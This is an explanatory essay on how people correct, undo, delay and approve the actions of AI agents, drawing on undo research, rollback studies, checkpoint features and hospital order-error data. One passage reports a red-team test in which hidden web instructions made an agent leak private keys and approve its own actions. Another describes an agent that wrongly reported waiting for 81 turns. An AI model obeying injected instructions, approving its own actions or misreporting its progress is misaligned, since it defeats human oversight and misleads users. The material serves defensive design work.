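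People can help by saying which existing work to keep and which to redo. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests starting a message with "Additional requirement, no need to restart" so that the agent doesn't throw away work, though it offers no test of the wording. This makes sense for adding a requirement such as step-free access, but when the correction is to a wrong date, it could encourage the agent to keep the calendar checks it made for the old date. It would be safer to write, "The 19th, not the 12th. Check everyone's calendar again, but keep the dietary notes."

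Sometimes it is better to start again with a complete request. Let *m* be the cost of letting the agent finish after a correction, *R* the cost of a fresh run, and *s* the chance that the corrected run succeeds. If the person would notice a failure and then start again, and the fresh run would work, continuing is cheaper when

*m* < *sR*.

If a fresh run takes ten minutes and a corrected run has a 50 per cent chance of success, continuing is worthwhile only if the agent would finish in less than five minutes. The risk of unnoticed failures makes starting again more attractive. The request for a fresh run should mention anything the agent has already booked or sent.

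## Undoing what an agent has already done

When a correction arrives after an agent has acted, someone has to deal with the results. The user might want an undo button like a text editor's, but the agent may have spent money or written to people, and software can reverse only part of that. Undo is complicated even within a single document, and the same complications have more serious consequences with agents.

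### Undo in ordinary software

Most programs offer linear undo, which reverses the user's commands one at a time, starting with the newest. This works well when someone notices a mistake immediately. If they notice it ten commands later, they have to undo ten good commands to reach the bad one.

Even undoing edits to a document requires a record of past actions as well as the document's current state. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi prove in *Reflections on Undo* that undo can't exactly reverse every command, including an earlier undo, in any realistic program. Suppose two people start with the same document. One types "12th" and presses undo, the other types "19th" and presses undo, and both are back where they started. If a second undo reversed the first, one person should get "12th" and the other "19th", but their documents are now identical, so the program can't determine which to restore from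 the document alone.

Selective undo removes one earlier command and keeps the later ones. Berlage developed an early version for graphical programs in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*. There are two main ways to do it. In the inverse model, the program adds the opposite command to the end of the history, for example deleting a shape the user created earlier. In the script model, the program removes the command from the history and recalculates everything after it, as if the user had never given the command.

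The results differ when later work depends on the command. In *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, Myers, Lai and colleagues asked nine Photoshop users about a picture in which several stars were copies of a first star. If the program undid the creation of the first star, all nine expected the copies to stay, which fits the inverse model. If the user had recoloured the first star before copying it, and then undid the recolouring, eight of the nine expected the copies to change colour too, which fits the script model. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that what they wanted depended on the situation.

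Similarly, an organiser who changes the date of a dinner wants the agent to redo the calendar checks but keep the dietary notes, and the order of the agent's actions doesn't show which steps to redo. The painters coped by putting anything they might want to change on a separate layer. When they hadn't done this, they usually started again.

### Four kinds of action

Agents add a second problem, because much of what they change lies outside any document. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into the text in its context, which software can always cut back, and the changes it has made to the world, which may be permanent. They sort actions into four classes according to their effect on the world:

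| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Leaves the world as it was | Reading a calendar |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a private planning page, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but another action makes the result acceptable | Booking a table, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it would cost far too much | Making a payment that has settled |

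Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which is slightly confusing. In computing, an idempotent action has the same effect whether a program does it once or twice. Switching a setting on is idempotent in that sense, but it does change the world.

The third class comes from databases, where a long job called a saga consists of steps that each have a compensating step. Whether compensation works depends on what the person now wants. Cancelling the table is enough for an organiser who only needs a new date, but not for one who needs the deposit back.

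The reversibility ratio of a task, *ρ*, describes the tools available for it:

*ρ* = (tools with no effect or a reversible effect) / (all tools).

The adaptation cost is the price of accommodating a change partway through:

adaptation cost = cost of reversing and compensating + cost of abandoned work.

The ratio is easy to calculate in advance, but it is based on the number of tools, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine search tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.9, even if it sends fifty emails. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions that can't be fully undone. This doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often.

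Their central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a compensable action conflicts with the new request, putting it right always takes some effort or expense. If an irreversible action conflicts with it, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. Both statements follow from the definitions of the classes, so no experiment could disprove them. They are still a useful reminder that a more capable model can't reverse an irreversible action, such as sending an email. Deciding which class a particular action belongs to is harder.

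### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for how far back to go. The software looks through the agent's past actions in order and stops at the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the revised request, using a language model to judge whether there is a conflict. If that is action *i*, the agent returns to the point just after action

*k* = *i* − 1.

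Where it can, the software reverses or compensates for everything the agent did after that point. It also removes those steps from the agent's context. The agent then makes a new plan that accounts for the current state of the world.

The best point to return to is the latest one before the conflict. Going back less far would leave the conflicting action in place, and going back further would mean reversing and abandoning more, which is never better under the proof's assumptions.

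In the following invented run, the organiser changes the date from the 12th to the 19th after step 6. Time is measured in minutes, and each abandoned step counts as one minute of lost work.

| Step | Action | Class | Still right for the 19th? | Cost to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check nine calendars for the 12th | No effect | No | 0 |
| 2 | Create a private planning page headed "12th" | Reversible | No | 1 |
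| 3 | Book a table for the 12th | Compensable | No | 6 |
| 4 | Read the guests' dietary notes | No effect | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Order a leaving present for a guest | Compensable | Yes | 8 |
| 6 | Email the invitations | Compensable | No | 4 |

The search passes over steps 1 and 2, because neither is compensable or irreversible, and stops at the table booking. So *i* is 3, and the agent returns to the point just after step 2. It cancels the table, sends back the present and corrects the invitations, which takes 6 + 8 + 4 = 18 minutes. It also abandons four steps, so the total is 22.

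| Where the agent returns to | Reversing | Abandoned steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after step 2 (the rule) | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Just after step 1 | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| The beginning | 19 | 6 | 25 |

The rule picks the cheapest of these points, but the organiser would be unhappy with the result. The planning page still has the wrong date at the top, and the context still contains nine people's availability for the wrong day. The agent has also returned a suitable present and lost the record of who is vegetarian.

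A selective repair would be better. The agent could cancel the table, correct the invitations and change the heading, which takes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 minutes. Counting the four steps that used the wrong date as lost work brings the total to 15, and the agent keeps the present and the dietary notes. The proof doesn't cover this option because it only compares points to return to. In effect, the rule is linear undo with a well-chosen stopping point, so it also discards good work done after that point.

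This run is deliberately awkward. An agent that does all its research before making any bookings will lose less good work. The proof also assumes that harmless and reversible actions never interfere with the new request. Zhai and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation. A capable model might well notice the old heading when it makes its new plan.

The order of reversal can matter too. The published procedure reverses actions from oldest to newest. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, undoing the folder's creation first may also delete the file, leaving nothing for the second reversal to act on. Reversing actions from newest to oldest avoids this.

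Returning to an earlier point takes less checking than selective repair. Someone only has to find the first action that went wrong, whereas selective repair also requires judging every later action. When nobody is sure what depended on the mistake, it may be safer to go back and lose some good work.

### How well the rule works in tests

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. In the main test, the agent used DeepSeek-V3. Each task began with eight steps of searching and drafting. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user made a change designed to contradict it. Another copy of the model scored the outcome from 1 to 5, based on both the agent's own account and the simulated emails, bookings and payments.

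| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions wasted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the agent had the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Add the change to the request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

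These are averages over 144 runs of each kind. Returning to the earliest conflict did about as well as restarting, since a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance, and it wasted far fewer actions. But it used 17 per cent more tokens, perhaps because the agent kept rereading a longer context. Where the earlier steps were only searches that take little compute to repeat, restarting might use less compute overall.

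Waste was low in large part because of the timing: there was only one conflicting action and nothing after it, so there was little to discard. In a further test, Zhai and colleagues replaced the model with a simple script and varied when the change arrived. Waste under the rule rose from 0.49 actions when the change came straight after the first compensable action to 2.10 when it came after all the compensable and irreversible ones. For a restart, it rose from 5.33 to 7.67.

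It is less clear that rolling back produces better work than carrying on. The benefit was largest when the user tightened a limit, such as a budget (2.72 compared with 1.92). It was small when the user replaced one detail with another, as the organiser does with the date (2.93 compared with 2.72), and there was none when the user added something (3.60 compared with 3.63).

The benefit also disappeared in the tasks with the most compensable and irreversible tools, where people would most want help. At a reversibility ratio of 0.5, rolling back scored 2.84 and carrying on scored 2.96. At 0.25, both scored 2.92. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to weaker models struggling to replan after a rollback.

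Compensation was also easier in the test than it would be in reality because all the tools were simulated. No restaurant refused a refund, and no guest missed the second email. The AI judge may also have missed some of the same errors as the agent, since both were DeepSeek models. The results are decent evidence that an agent needn't redo eight steps of research because the ninth action was wrong, but they don't show that the rule can undo the effects of a long and messy run.

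### An earlier proposal: act first, check afterwards

Two years earlier, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *GoEx* that agents be built around undo. They argued that people often find it much easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code that will carry it out. An agent should therefore act first and let the person check afterwards, as long as the person can undo the action or knows that the damage is limited.

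GoEx, software for running agents' actions, offers two kinds of undo. With reversal, a language model writes, for each action, another action that undoes it. With versioning, the software keeps the earlier state and can return to it.

For a database, reversal lets other people keep working while the user decides whether to keep a change, but it relies on the model writing a command that correctly undoes the action. GoEx tests each action and its undo command on a small imitation of the database. The model also creates the imitation, so one misunderstanding could make the action, the undo command and the test all wrong. Versioning is more dependable because the database holds the change open until the user accepts or cancels it, but it slows the database down. For files, GoEx uses Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, and confines the agent to a single folder.

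Actions on online services are harder to undo because GoEx can't save a copy of someone else's system. Instead, it keeps a table of actions and their known opposites. For a new action, it prompts the model for an opposite and records whether that worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model "be wrong at most once", but a single mistake could still lose a full inbox. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and allow only the actions in it. Some actions become reversible with a little preparation, such as saving a copy of an email before deleting it.

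When an action can't be undone, GoEx limits which accounts the agent can use. If the request mentions Slack, a workplace messaging service, the agent gets the user's Slack credentials but not their bank's. The paper opens with an example in which an assistant is supposed to email the user's boss and sends something sensitive to the wrong person. Limiting accounts is sensible, but it wouldn't prevent that mistake, because the assistant needs access to email to do the job.

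Patil and colleagues present a design, but they don't measure how often its undo actions succeed or test their claim that results are easier to check than the process. They compare checking results to tasting a cake instead of checking its recipe, and concede that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process. Undo gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't help if they miss it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study missed 11 of 24 wrong answers even with the finished answers in front of them.

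### What checkpoints restore

The most widely available undo for agents is the checkpoint, a saved state to which a person or agent can return. Several coding agents create checkpoints automatically, but what they save varies:

| Product | What going back restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with the agent's own editing tools | Files changed by shell commands |
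| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | The person's own edits |
| Replit | The app and its settings, plus the development database if the person selects it | The production database, which has a separate procedure |
| Kiro | Files that the agent changed, along with the conversation | Anything outside the files and conversation |

According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Claude Code tracks file changes only when the agent uses one of three editing tools. If the agent alters or deletes a file with a shell command instead, rewinding won't restore it. This gap is easy to overlook because the two kinds of change may look similar on screen.

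Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* warns that rolling back to a checkpoint removes every change made after it, just as linear undo does. By default, though, a rollback doesn't change the database. This protects any data people have entered since the checkpoint, but it could leave old code running against a database that the agent has reorganised.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, automatically cleans up its checkpoints, so it tells people to use Git for permanent history. According to a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor also deliberately leaves out the restore button for agents running in the cloud, because their changes aren't on the user's computer.

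Restoring a checkpoint in Kiro rewinds the conversation as well as the files, because the agent might otherwise continue as if its deleted edits were still there. But this presumably also removes anything the person explained after the checkpoint, and they may have to explain it again.

The agent can also forget things that are still true. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that restored agents can repeat actions that had already taken effect, including payments. If an agent pays a deposit and the software then rewinds its context to before the payment, its context no longer includes the payment, but the money is still gone. The software should therefore keep a separate list of outside actions and show it to the agent after every rollback. Mancini and colleagues identified the same need for a record in text editors.

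### Agents that go back by themselves

An agent could also decide to go back without waiting for a person. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give an agent a rollback tool, but calling it only triggers a review, in which a separate call to a language model determines whether to go back. The software also schedules reviews itself, more often when a run looks doubtful, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck.

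If the reviewer chooses to go back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle no longer exists. It restores that state but carries some knowledge forward, including the goal, facts about the environment, routes that worked earlier and the reason for the failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. An agent planning a dinner would keep "this restaurant can't seat nine" and drop "we have a table". This is more careful than deleting everything after the checkpoint, which would have erased the agent's dietary notes in the invented run.

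The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. This modest gain depends on an environment that software can restore, such as the simulated world Yu and colleagues used. The method cannot undo the effect of an invitation that nine guests have already read.

Wang and colleagues give another reason for modest expectations for undo. They examined 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents, using a Claude model to trace each failure to its source. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 31 per cent of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state.

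A rollback is more likely to help when a person also corrects the agent, because the agent then has different instructions on its second attempt. If an agent misreads a date and rolls back on its own, it will probably misread the date again.

Researchers have paid much less attention to undoing agents' actions than to agents' memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. They found 269 that deal with retrieving that information and only 27 that offer any way to roll back decisions based on it. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. The survey isn't exhaustive, and the team classified the works itself. But it searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the true share of works that offer rollback could well be even lower.

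### Labelling tools by whether people can undo them

To rely on undo, a person needs to know beforehand which actions it covers. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labeling every tool with this information. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

| Label | Suggested rule for the agent | Number of tools |
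|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| Compensable | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

"Hard to recover" covers cases that need another person's help or an unpredictable amount of work. Of the 203 tools that change anything, Waghmare and Sufi consider more than half irreversible and only 15 per cent restorable.

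An action can be called restorable if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

By the third condition, sending a message to outsiders is irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Which classification fits depends on the email. A second message can correct a wrong date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a colleague's salary to nine people. A single label for the email tool can't reflect this difference, so the software would also have to check each email's content and recipients.

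The labels are debatable. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with AI help and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more cautious. Some of the differences depended on whether to count people who might happen to see a change.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's action after someone else had worked on the same material. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept the later work. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

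Git and databases had the same problem. After an agent saved a change in Git and a colleague saved another on top, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it did before the agent started, so the undo would have passed a test that only compared the two states.

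These tests show that an undo command should check for later work before it runs. If it finds any, it should merge the changes or ask a person. The tests were small, used invented data, and were chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often undo fails in practice.

Labels could also let software refuse any action that an agent can't take back. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried this with simulated customer-service tasks. Before each action that would change something, the system looked for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and blocked the action if it found none that was good enough. Across six models and three types of business, average scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations. For a small model handling airline bookings, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. For a larger one handling shop orders, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed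 tasks, not avoided harm, so some of the blocked actions may have been worth blocking. But many useful actions are hard to reverse, and an agent that never takes them will leave much of its job undone.

Labels may be more useful for telling people what undo will do before they press it. For the dinner in the worked example, the interface could show:

| The agent's action | What undo would do |
|---|---|
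| Planning page | Change the heading to the 19th |
| Table for the 12th | Cancel it and lose the deposit |
| Leaving present | Keep it |
| Invitations | Send a correction; seven of the nine guests have opened the first email |

The organiser could then change any row, for instance by phoning the restaurant about the deposit. The last row also shows that two guests haven't seen the wrong date yet, so a quick correction might still reach them first.

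## Holding actions back so they can still be cancelled

Cancelling an invitation before it goes out is much easier than making up for one that guests have already read. A delayed send gives people a short time to cancel, while a confirmation holds the action until someone approves it. A short delay works well for people's own slips, which they tend to notice quickly, but less well for an agent's mistakes, because the person may not be watching the agent.

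### Gmail's Undo Send

Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced the best-known delayed send, Gmail's Undo Send, after emailing the wrong Larry. It remained an experiment until 2015, when Google made it an official feature of Gmail's web version, according to Fortune (2015). Despite the name, Gmail doesn't retrieve a message that has gone out. It works like this:

1. The person presses Send, and Gmail holds the message.
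2. A notice appears with the words "Message sent" and an Undo link.
3. If the person clicks Undo in time, Gmail cancels the message and reopens it as a draft.
4. Otherwise, Gmail sends it and the chance to cancel is gone.

Gmail holds an email for five seconds before sending it, unless the user changes the delay to 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that the email can't be recalled after that.

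Leggett theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. The announcement gives no data on this and also mentions emails that people regret the next morning, which no practical delay would catch.

If the person's browser crashes during the wait, Gmail still sends the message. This makes sense for an email that someone wrote and decided to send, but less sense for an action that an agent chose, because a lost connection may mean that nobody had a chance to cancel it. An agent's riskier actions should probably stay on hold until the person is back.

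### A list of pending actions

An agent can order several actions within seconds of each other, and a separate Undo notice for each would be hard to keep up with. A single list would be easier. For the dinner with the wrong date, it might look like this:

| Pending action | Details | Goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Email the invitations | Nine guests, "Thursday the 12th at 7 pm" | In 30 seconds |
| Add the dinner to the team calendar | Thursday the 12th | In 30 seconds |
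| Pay the restaurant's deposit | £90 | When the organiser approves it |

The organiser could correct the email, cancel only the deposit or release all three actions together. If they change the date in one row, the software should pause every other row that contains the 12th, since they probably share the same mistake. A button that releases everything saves time when the list is right, but one careless click could let several mistakes through, so it would be safer to exclude payments from that button.

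The stop button should also freeze the countdowns on held actions. Otherwise, an organiser could stop the agent and still see the invitations go out 20 seconds later. If an action has been waiting for hours, the software should check that it still makes sense before releasing it, because the restaurant, for example, may have given the table to someone else.

### How many errors a delay catches

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates why delays work better for some errors than others. Let *q* be the chance that the person would ever notice the error, *t* the typical time they would take to notice it and *D* the length of the delay. If someone who is going to notice is equally likely to do so in each second that passes, the chance of catching the error in time is

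*q*(1 − exp(−*D*/*t*)).

Suppose people eventually notice 80 per cent of their own slips, typically after 5 seconds, but only 20 per cent of an agent's errors, typically after a minute, because they are doing something else. For the last column, suppose the software alerts the person and shows the doubtful detail, which raises *q* to 60 per cent and lowers *t* to 20 seconds.

| Delay | Own slip | Agent's error | Agent's error, with an alert |
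|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 51% | 2% | 13% |
| 10 seconds | 69% | 3% | 24% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 8% | 47% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 20% | 60% |

With these numbers, a ten-second delay catches most slips but hardly any of the agent's errors. Even an endless delay would catch only a fifth of the agent's errors, because a delay doesn't prompt the person to look. A 30-second delay with an alert works better than a five-minute delay without one.

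The alert should give the user useful information, and the agent's own trace may contain it. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. Software could show such conflicts next to the pending action, for example "Your calendar has this dinner on the 19th". A separate AI reviewer would have to find them, and it would miss some. Wang and colleagues judged that a reviewer could have caught the problem in 74 per cent of the runs, but they didn't rerun any with a reviewer in place.

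Without this kind of help, a short delay will often end before anything looks wrong. In most of the same runs, the typical gap between an error and its visible result was two-thirds of the run, which would be 20 minutes in a half-hour task with steps of equal length.

### How quickly people notice after sending

The best data on this come from hospitals, where software records when clinicians order a treatment and when they cancel it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) counted 21.4 million orders in one health system in 2018, of which clinicians cancelled 1.8 per cent within 30 minutes.

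Some of those cancellations did not involve errors, so the team looked for a pattern more likely to indicate one. In one analysis, they counted cases in which a clinician cancelled a medication order and, within ten minutes, ordered the same drug for the same patient at a different frequency. They phoned clinicians soon afterwards and classed 130 of 151 cases as real frequency errors.

| Time from order to cancellation | Orders cancelled | Share of the 30-minute total |
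|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 6,184 | 47% |
| Up to 10 minutes | 8,560 | 65% |
| Up to 20 minutes | 11,568 | 88% |
| Up to 30 minutes | 13,186 | 100% |

More than half of these clinicians took over five minutes to cancel, so a 30-second delay would have ended too soon for them. The published figures don't show how many cancelled within the first few seconds, which is the number needed to test Leggett's theory.

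The model also seems too simple. Cancellations fell by 62 per cent between the first five minutes and the next five, from 6,184 to 2,376, but then by only 29 per cent, to 1,692. If everyone had the same typical time to notice, the two drops would be about equal. Some people seem to notice almost at once and others much later. A delay of a few seconds would be enough for the first group, but the second needs undo or compensation.

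These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed and mix slips with planning errors. They may also include errors that a colleague pointed out. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews 15 studies. In one, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders identified. In another, the median time from order to cancellation was about 23 minutes.

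The review found very little research on how clinicians notice their own errors. In one of the studies, doctors said they usually noticed the error when they looked over the order after signing it. If so, a countdown should show the person the whole email and its recipients to reread, instead of a small notice in the corner of the screen.

### Confirmation

The main difference between a delay and a confirmation is that a delayed action goes ahead if the person does nothing, while an action that needs confirmation keeps waiting. Requiring confirmation is therefore safer when nobody is watching, but it interrupts the person and can leave the agent idle for hours.

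Confirmations can work, and they work better when people have to think about them. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues of ways to stop clinicians placing orders for the wrong patient. One group clicked once to confirm the patient's displayed name, gender and age. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. Compared with no check, the click lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent and the typing by 41 per cent.

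The typing took 6.6 seconds per ordering session in that trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. In the emergency department the article itself describes, it took 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for staff who knew the system better.

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) describes a confirmation combined with a short delay. In five emergency departments, clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session, and couldn't do so for the first 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch).

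The check took an average of 4.2 seconds, but it appeared nearly 1,300 times for each error it prevented, which adds up to 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The real figure is probably higher, because the study counted only orders that the clinician soon cancelled and placed again for another patient, and clinicians would have caught those errors anyway. Spector and colleagues say such near misses can be up to 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient. If the check prevents the same share of both, it could take up to 150 hours to prevent one error that would have reached a patient. A hospital might still think that worthwhile, but it would be far too long for low-stakes actions such as sending dinner invitations.

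Typing the important detail could also work as a check on an agent. Before the invitations go out, the software could ask the organiser "What date is the dinner?" without showing the agent's answer. If they type "19th" and the email gives "12th", the software holds the email. This would catch an agent's misreading or a slip in the original request, but not the error of an organiser who wrongly believes the dinner is on the 12th. The hospital trial suggests that the check could be worth the effort for important actions, but it tested the check on people's own errors, and checking an agent's might be different.

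### Approving without reading

People who see the same request repeatedly may approve it without reading it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers became less likely to reject a planted dangerous command as they handled more requests.

Garrod and colleagues report interviews in which clinicians describe the same habit. Slow ordering systems with many steps led to frustration, "inattentive clicking" and "clicking fatigue", and long, indirect alerts made clinicians tired of alerts in general. One clinician placed orders in a hurry and relied on the pharmacist to catch any mistakes. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the experiment with the planted command.

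Confirmations can still work after people get used to them, though. Two years after Green and colleagues introduced their check, wrong-patient orders were still 24.8 per cent below the original rate, so most of the benefit had lasted. Doctors could answer the check at a glance, and the forced pause kept them from clicking it away immediately. Someone approving an agent's commands may have to work out what each one does, which makes it more tempting to just click "yes".

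Frequent requests can also cause errors in the person's other work. Spector and colleagues report that when researchers interviewed clinicians who had just placed an order for the wrong patient, interruptions accounted for 80.6 per cent of the errors and clicking on a neighbouring name in a list for only 10.6 per cent. An agent that interrupts important work to ask for approval might cause a mistake in that work while preventing one of its own.

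### Magentic-UI's approval rules

Microsoft's Magentic-UI tries to ask only about risky actions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a component called ActionGuard that examines each action before the agent carries it out. The developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the person to approve or reject it |
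| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model decide whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | Goes ahead |

Much depends on how well the language model judges each action, since a click can open a menu or pay for a holiday. People can also list websites that the agent may visit freely. To visit any other site, the agent has to ask permission, giving the address, the page title and its reason.

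The team tested the system on 24 hostile scenarios, such as web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. None of the attacks worked with the normal settings. The team then turned off the protections, which also included isolating the agent from the person's files and accounts. Hidden instructions could then get the agent to leak private security keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. Requiring approval protects people only if the agent can't give the approval itself. Because the team turned off several protections at once, the test doesn't show how much the approvals contributed.

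Twelve people tried Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues analysed. Six thought approving the addition of an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary. Two were happy with the number of approval requests, and two preferred more than were strictly necessary. People particularly wanted to approve payments, and one mentioned sending emails. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves.

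Four participants wanted an option besides yes and no. This is a good argument for a list of pending actions that people can edit. If an email is right apart from the date, the person can correct just the date.

Approval requests may also reassure people more than they should. The participant who trusted the aquarium prices from an unofficial website felt confident about leaving several tasks running because the system seemed to have a lot of safeguards. But ActionGuard is meant to stop harmful actions, not to catch mistakes like a wrong price.

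### Matching the friction to the action

Magentic-UI's labels mainly reflect whether an action is reversible, so uploading a holiday photo leads to the same request as uploading a contract. Waghmare and Sufi's labels for tools have a similar limitation. It would make sense to consider the cost of a mistake as well:

| | A mistake costs little | A mistake costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Act, and record it in the trace | Act, then alert the person while they can still undo it |
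| Hard to reverse | Wait briefly, showing the details | Ask, and have the person enter the most important detail |

Adding a pizza to a cart belongs in the top left. Moving a whole team's meetings belongs in the top right, because the agent can move them back but people may miss one in the meantime. A thank-you message to the restaurant is hard to take back but unlikely to do harm, so a few seconds' delay is enough. Sending a colleague's salary to nine people belongs in the bottom right.

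This would keep confirmations rare, which should help people take them seriously. But somebody has to decide where each action belongs, and one label per tool isn't enough. The software also has to add up small actions. If an agent may spend £20 per purchase without asking, it could spend £1,000 in an afternoon by making 50 purchases. A limit on total spending would prevent this.

### Work that can't wait

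Holding an action back can do harm. While a restaurant booking waits for approval, someone else may take the last table. A delay of a few seconds can matter more in an emergency department than in an office. People need a "Send now" button for such cases and a way to exempt certain actions in advance. Actions that limit damage, such as stopping a payment or withdrawing an agent's access to an account, should normally happen at once.

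Delays can also mislead the agent, which may continue as though the action had already happened. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that stalled because of a similar false belief. In a simulated software company, it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing done. That message was misdirected, not held, but an agent that believes a held message has been sent could wait just as pointlessly.

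While an email is on hold, the tool call should therefore return something like "held until 18:04, not yet sent" rather than Gmail's "Message sent". When the wait is over, the software should add a second result showing whether the message went out or the person edited or cancelled it. If the organiser changes the date in the pending email, the agent needs to see that too, or it will keep planning for the 12th.

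While the invitations are on hold, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on them, such as looking up directions to the restaurant, but it shouldn't start chasing guests for replies. Sometimes the next step has to wait. If the invitations have to include a booking reference, the agent can't finish them until the restaurant has accepted the booking. Ten steps that each depend on the one before, each with a 30-second hold, would add five minutes to a task.

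Delays therefore work better for actions at the end of a chain, such as sending the invitations, than for those in the middle. For the dinner, the software could ask the organiser to approve the date before the agent books the table, and then delay only the invitations. If the organiser cancels the booking, the software should also cancel the delayed invitations.

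## Letting people edit the plan and do part of the work

A held email gives the organiser a last chance to change what an agent has written. Other designs involve the person earlier, by letting them edit the agent's plan, take over the browser for a few steps, or work on part of a document while the agent does the rest. Unger and Narayanan argue for this kind of design by imagining coding agents that produce finished programs without readable source code. Programmers would have nothing to work on, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them. Unger and Narayanan want agents in fields such as law and medicine to produce an equivalent of source code, so that people can work directly on the intermediate steps.

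Taking part might also make errors easier to catch. An organiser who chose the date and the restaurant can check the invitation against those choices, while someone who only approves it may have nothing to compare it with. This is plausible, but most studies of shared work have measured other things, such as whether the task succeeded and whether people liked the system.

### Editing the plan

A plan lets people correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. In Magentic-UI, the agent lists its steps in plain language. The person can edit the list or type a request for changes, and the agent starts only after the person accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan can help even when the request is clear. For example, someone who asks for a laptop charger may see that the agent plans to search Amazon and know that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

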